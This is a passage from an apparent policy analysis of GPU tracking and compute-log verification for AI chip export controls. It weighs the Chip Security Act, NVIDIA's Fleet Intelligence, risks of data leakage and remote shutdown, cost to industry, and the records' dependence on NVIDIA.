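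Even brief answers can reveal more as they accumulate. A series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts a major experiment, and a history of outages might show how reliable a country's computers are. An adversary could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. It could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so a country that agrees to share data cannot know how much it is revealing.

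A purely domestic system avoids the most serious part of this problem because military clusters can have separate arrangements. Commercial secrets would still need protection, but a court can punish an auditor who leaks them, whereas no comparable authority could punish a foreign government for misusing what its inspectors learned.

### Hackers and remote shutdown

Hoefer (2025) warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a tracking system could give attackers a new way in and reveal the location of sensitive sites. The management-controller faults described earlier support this concern, since one of them was in code for logging telemetry. Fleet Intelligence gathers data about more than 100,000 GPUs in one cloud service, which could make that service an attractive target.

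NVIDIA's agent limits the danger by only reading data, although a bug could still let an attacker do more than NVIDIA intended. A compute log could reduce the risk further by keeping readings at the site and sending out only checkpoints. Hoefer's other objection, that an operator could route location tests through another computer, applies mainly to tests that don't require the chip's signature, although an operator who had extracted the chip's key could still cheat.

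In 2025, Chinese officials warned NVIDIA against adding tracking features to its chips and against "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected again in July 2026, when US lawmakers moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills in the defence bill.

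NVIDIA says its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A foreign government cannot easily confirm this, because much of the GPUs' firmware is closed. Some governance proposals would deliberately build remote shutdown into chips, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving that power to the few countries that produce them. The IAEA cannot remotely shut down nuclear facilities, and it inspects them with each government's consent.

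A compute log can work without any means of shutting down a chip, especially if records leave through a one-way link. With such a link, joining the log would give the verifier no new control, though the chip itself could still contain a hidden function. An agreement would be easier to defend politically if it kept record-keeping separate from any system for disabling hardware.

### Cost and dependence on one company

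The cost to the US government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House version would require about $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. Industry is more worried about its own costs. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association as calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

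NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens that objection, at least for a rough location check, but it doesn't show that the check would work against a skilled smuggler. Hoefer argues that honest companies would bear most of the burden while smugglers found ways around the system. This is a fair criticism of any scheme that covers only those who enrol, though the factory-to-installation tracking described earlier would help.

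The former congressman is more concerned about lost sales. In 1998, Congress placed commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign companies responded by selling satellites without American parts. The article warns that chip buyers could also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

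The Huawei figures are weak evidence about the effect of tracking. NVIDIA's sales to Chinese data centres had fallen to nearly zero by August, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, which left many Chinese buyers with little choice. The satellite example is more relevant, but those rules restricted sales, while a log only adds a condition to a sale. Buyers who fear surveillance might still look for other suppliers.

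The objection that the records depend on NVIDIA is harder to answer. NVIDIA sells the chips, writes the agent, runs the service that receives the data, and decides whether each GPU has passed attestation. It would also lose sales if it found that a large customer was breaking the rules. Its new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board. Adrian Balfour, the founder of an advisory firm, says in The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns* that the critical question is who can hire and fire that officer and set their pay.

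Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore over suspected chip diversion. It denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's chief executive said NVIDIA had "counted every one" of the GPUs that Megaspeed deployed. That count may be correct, but investigators need evidence they can check without relying on the company that sold the chips.

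A verifier using the same equipment could reduce its dependence on NVIDIA by writing its own agent, checking the GPUs' signed measurements itself and sending the operator's checkpoints to witnesses with no connection to NVIDIA. It would still depend on NVIDIA for the keys in the chips and the reference manifests. A system built only around NVIDIA would also not cover Huawei's chips, so an agreement between the United States and China would need a common record format and, for each manufacturer, a root of trust that both governments accepted.
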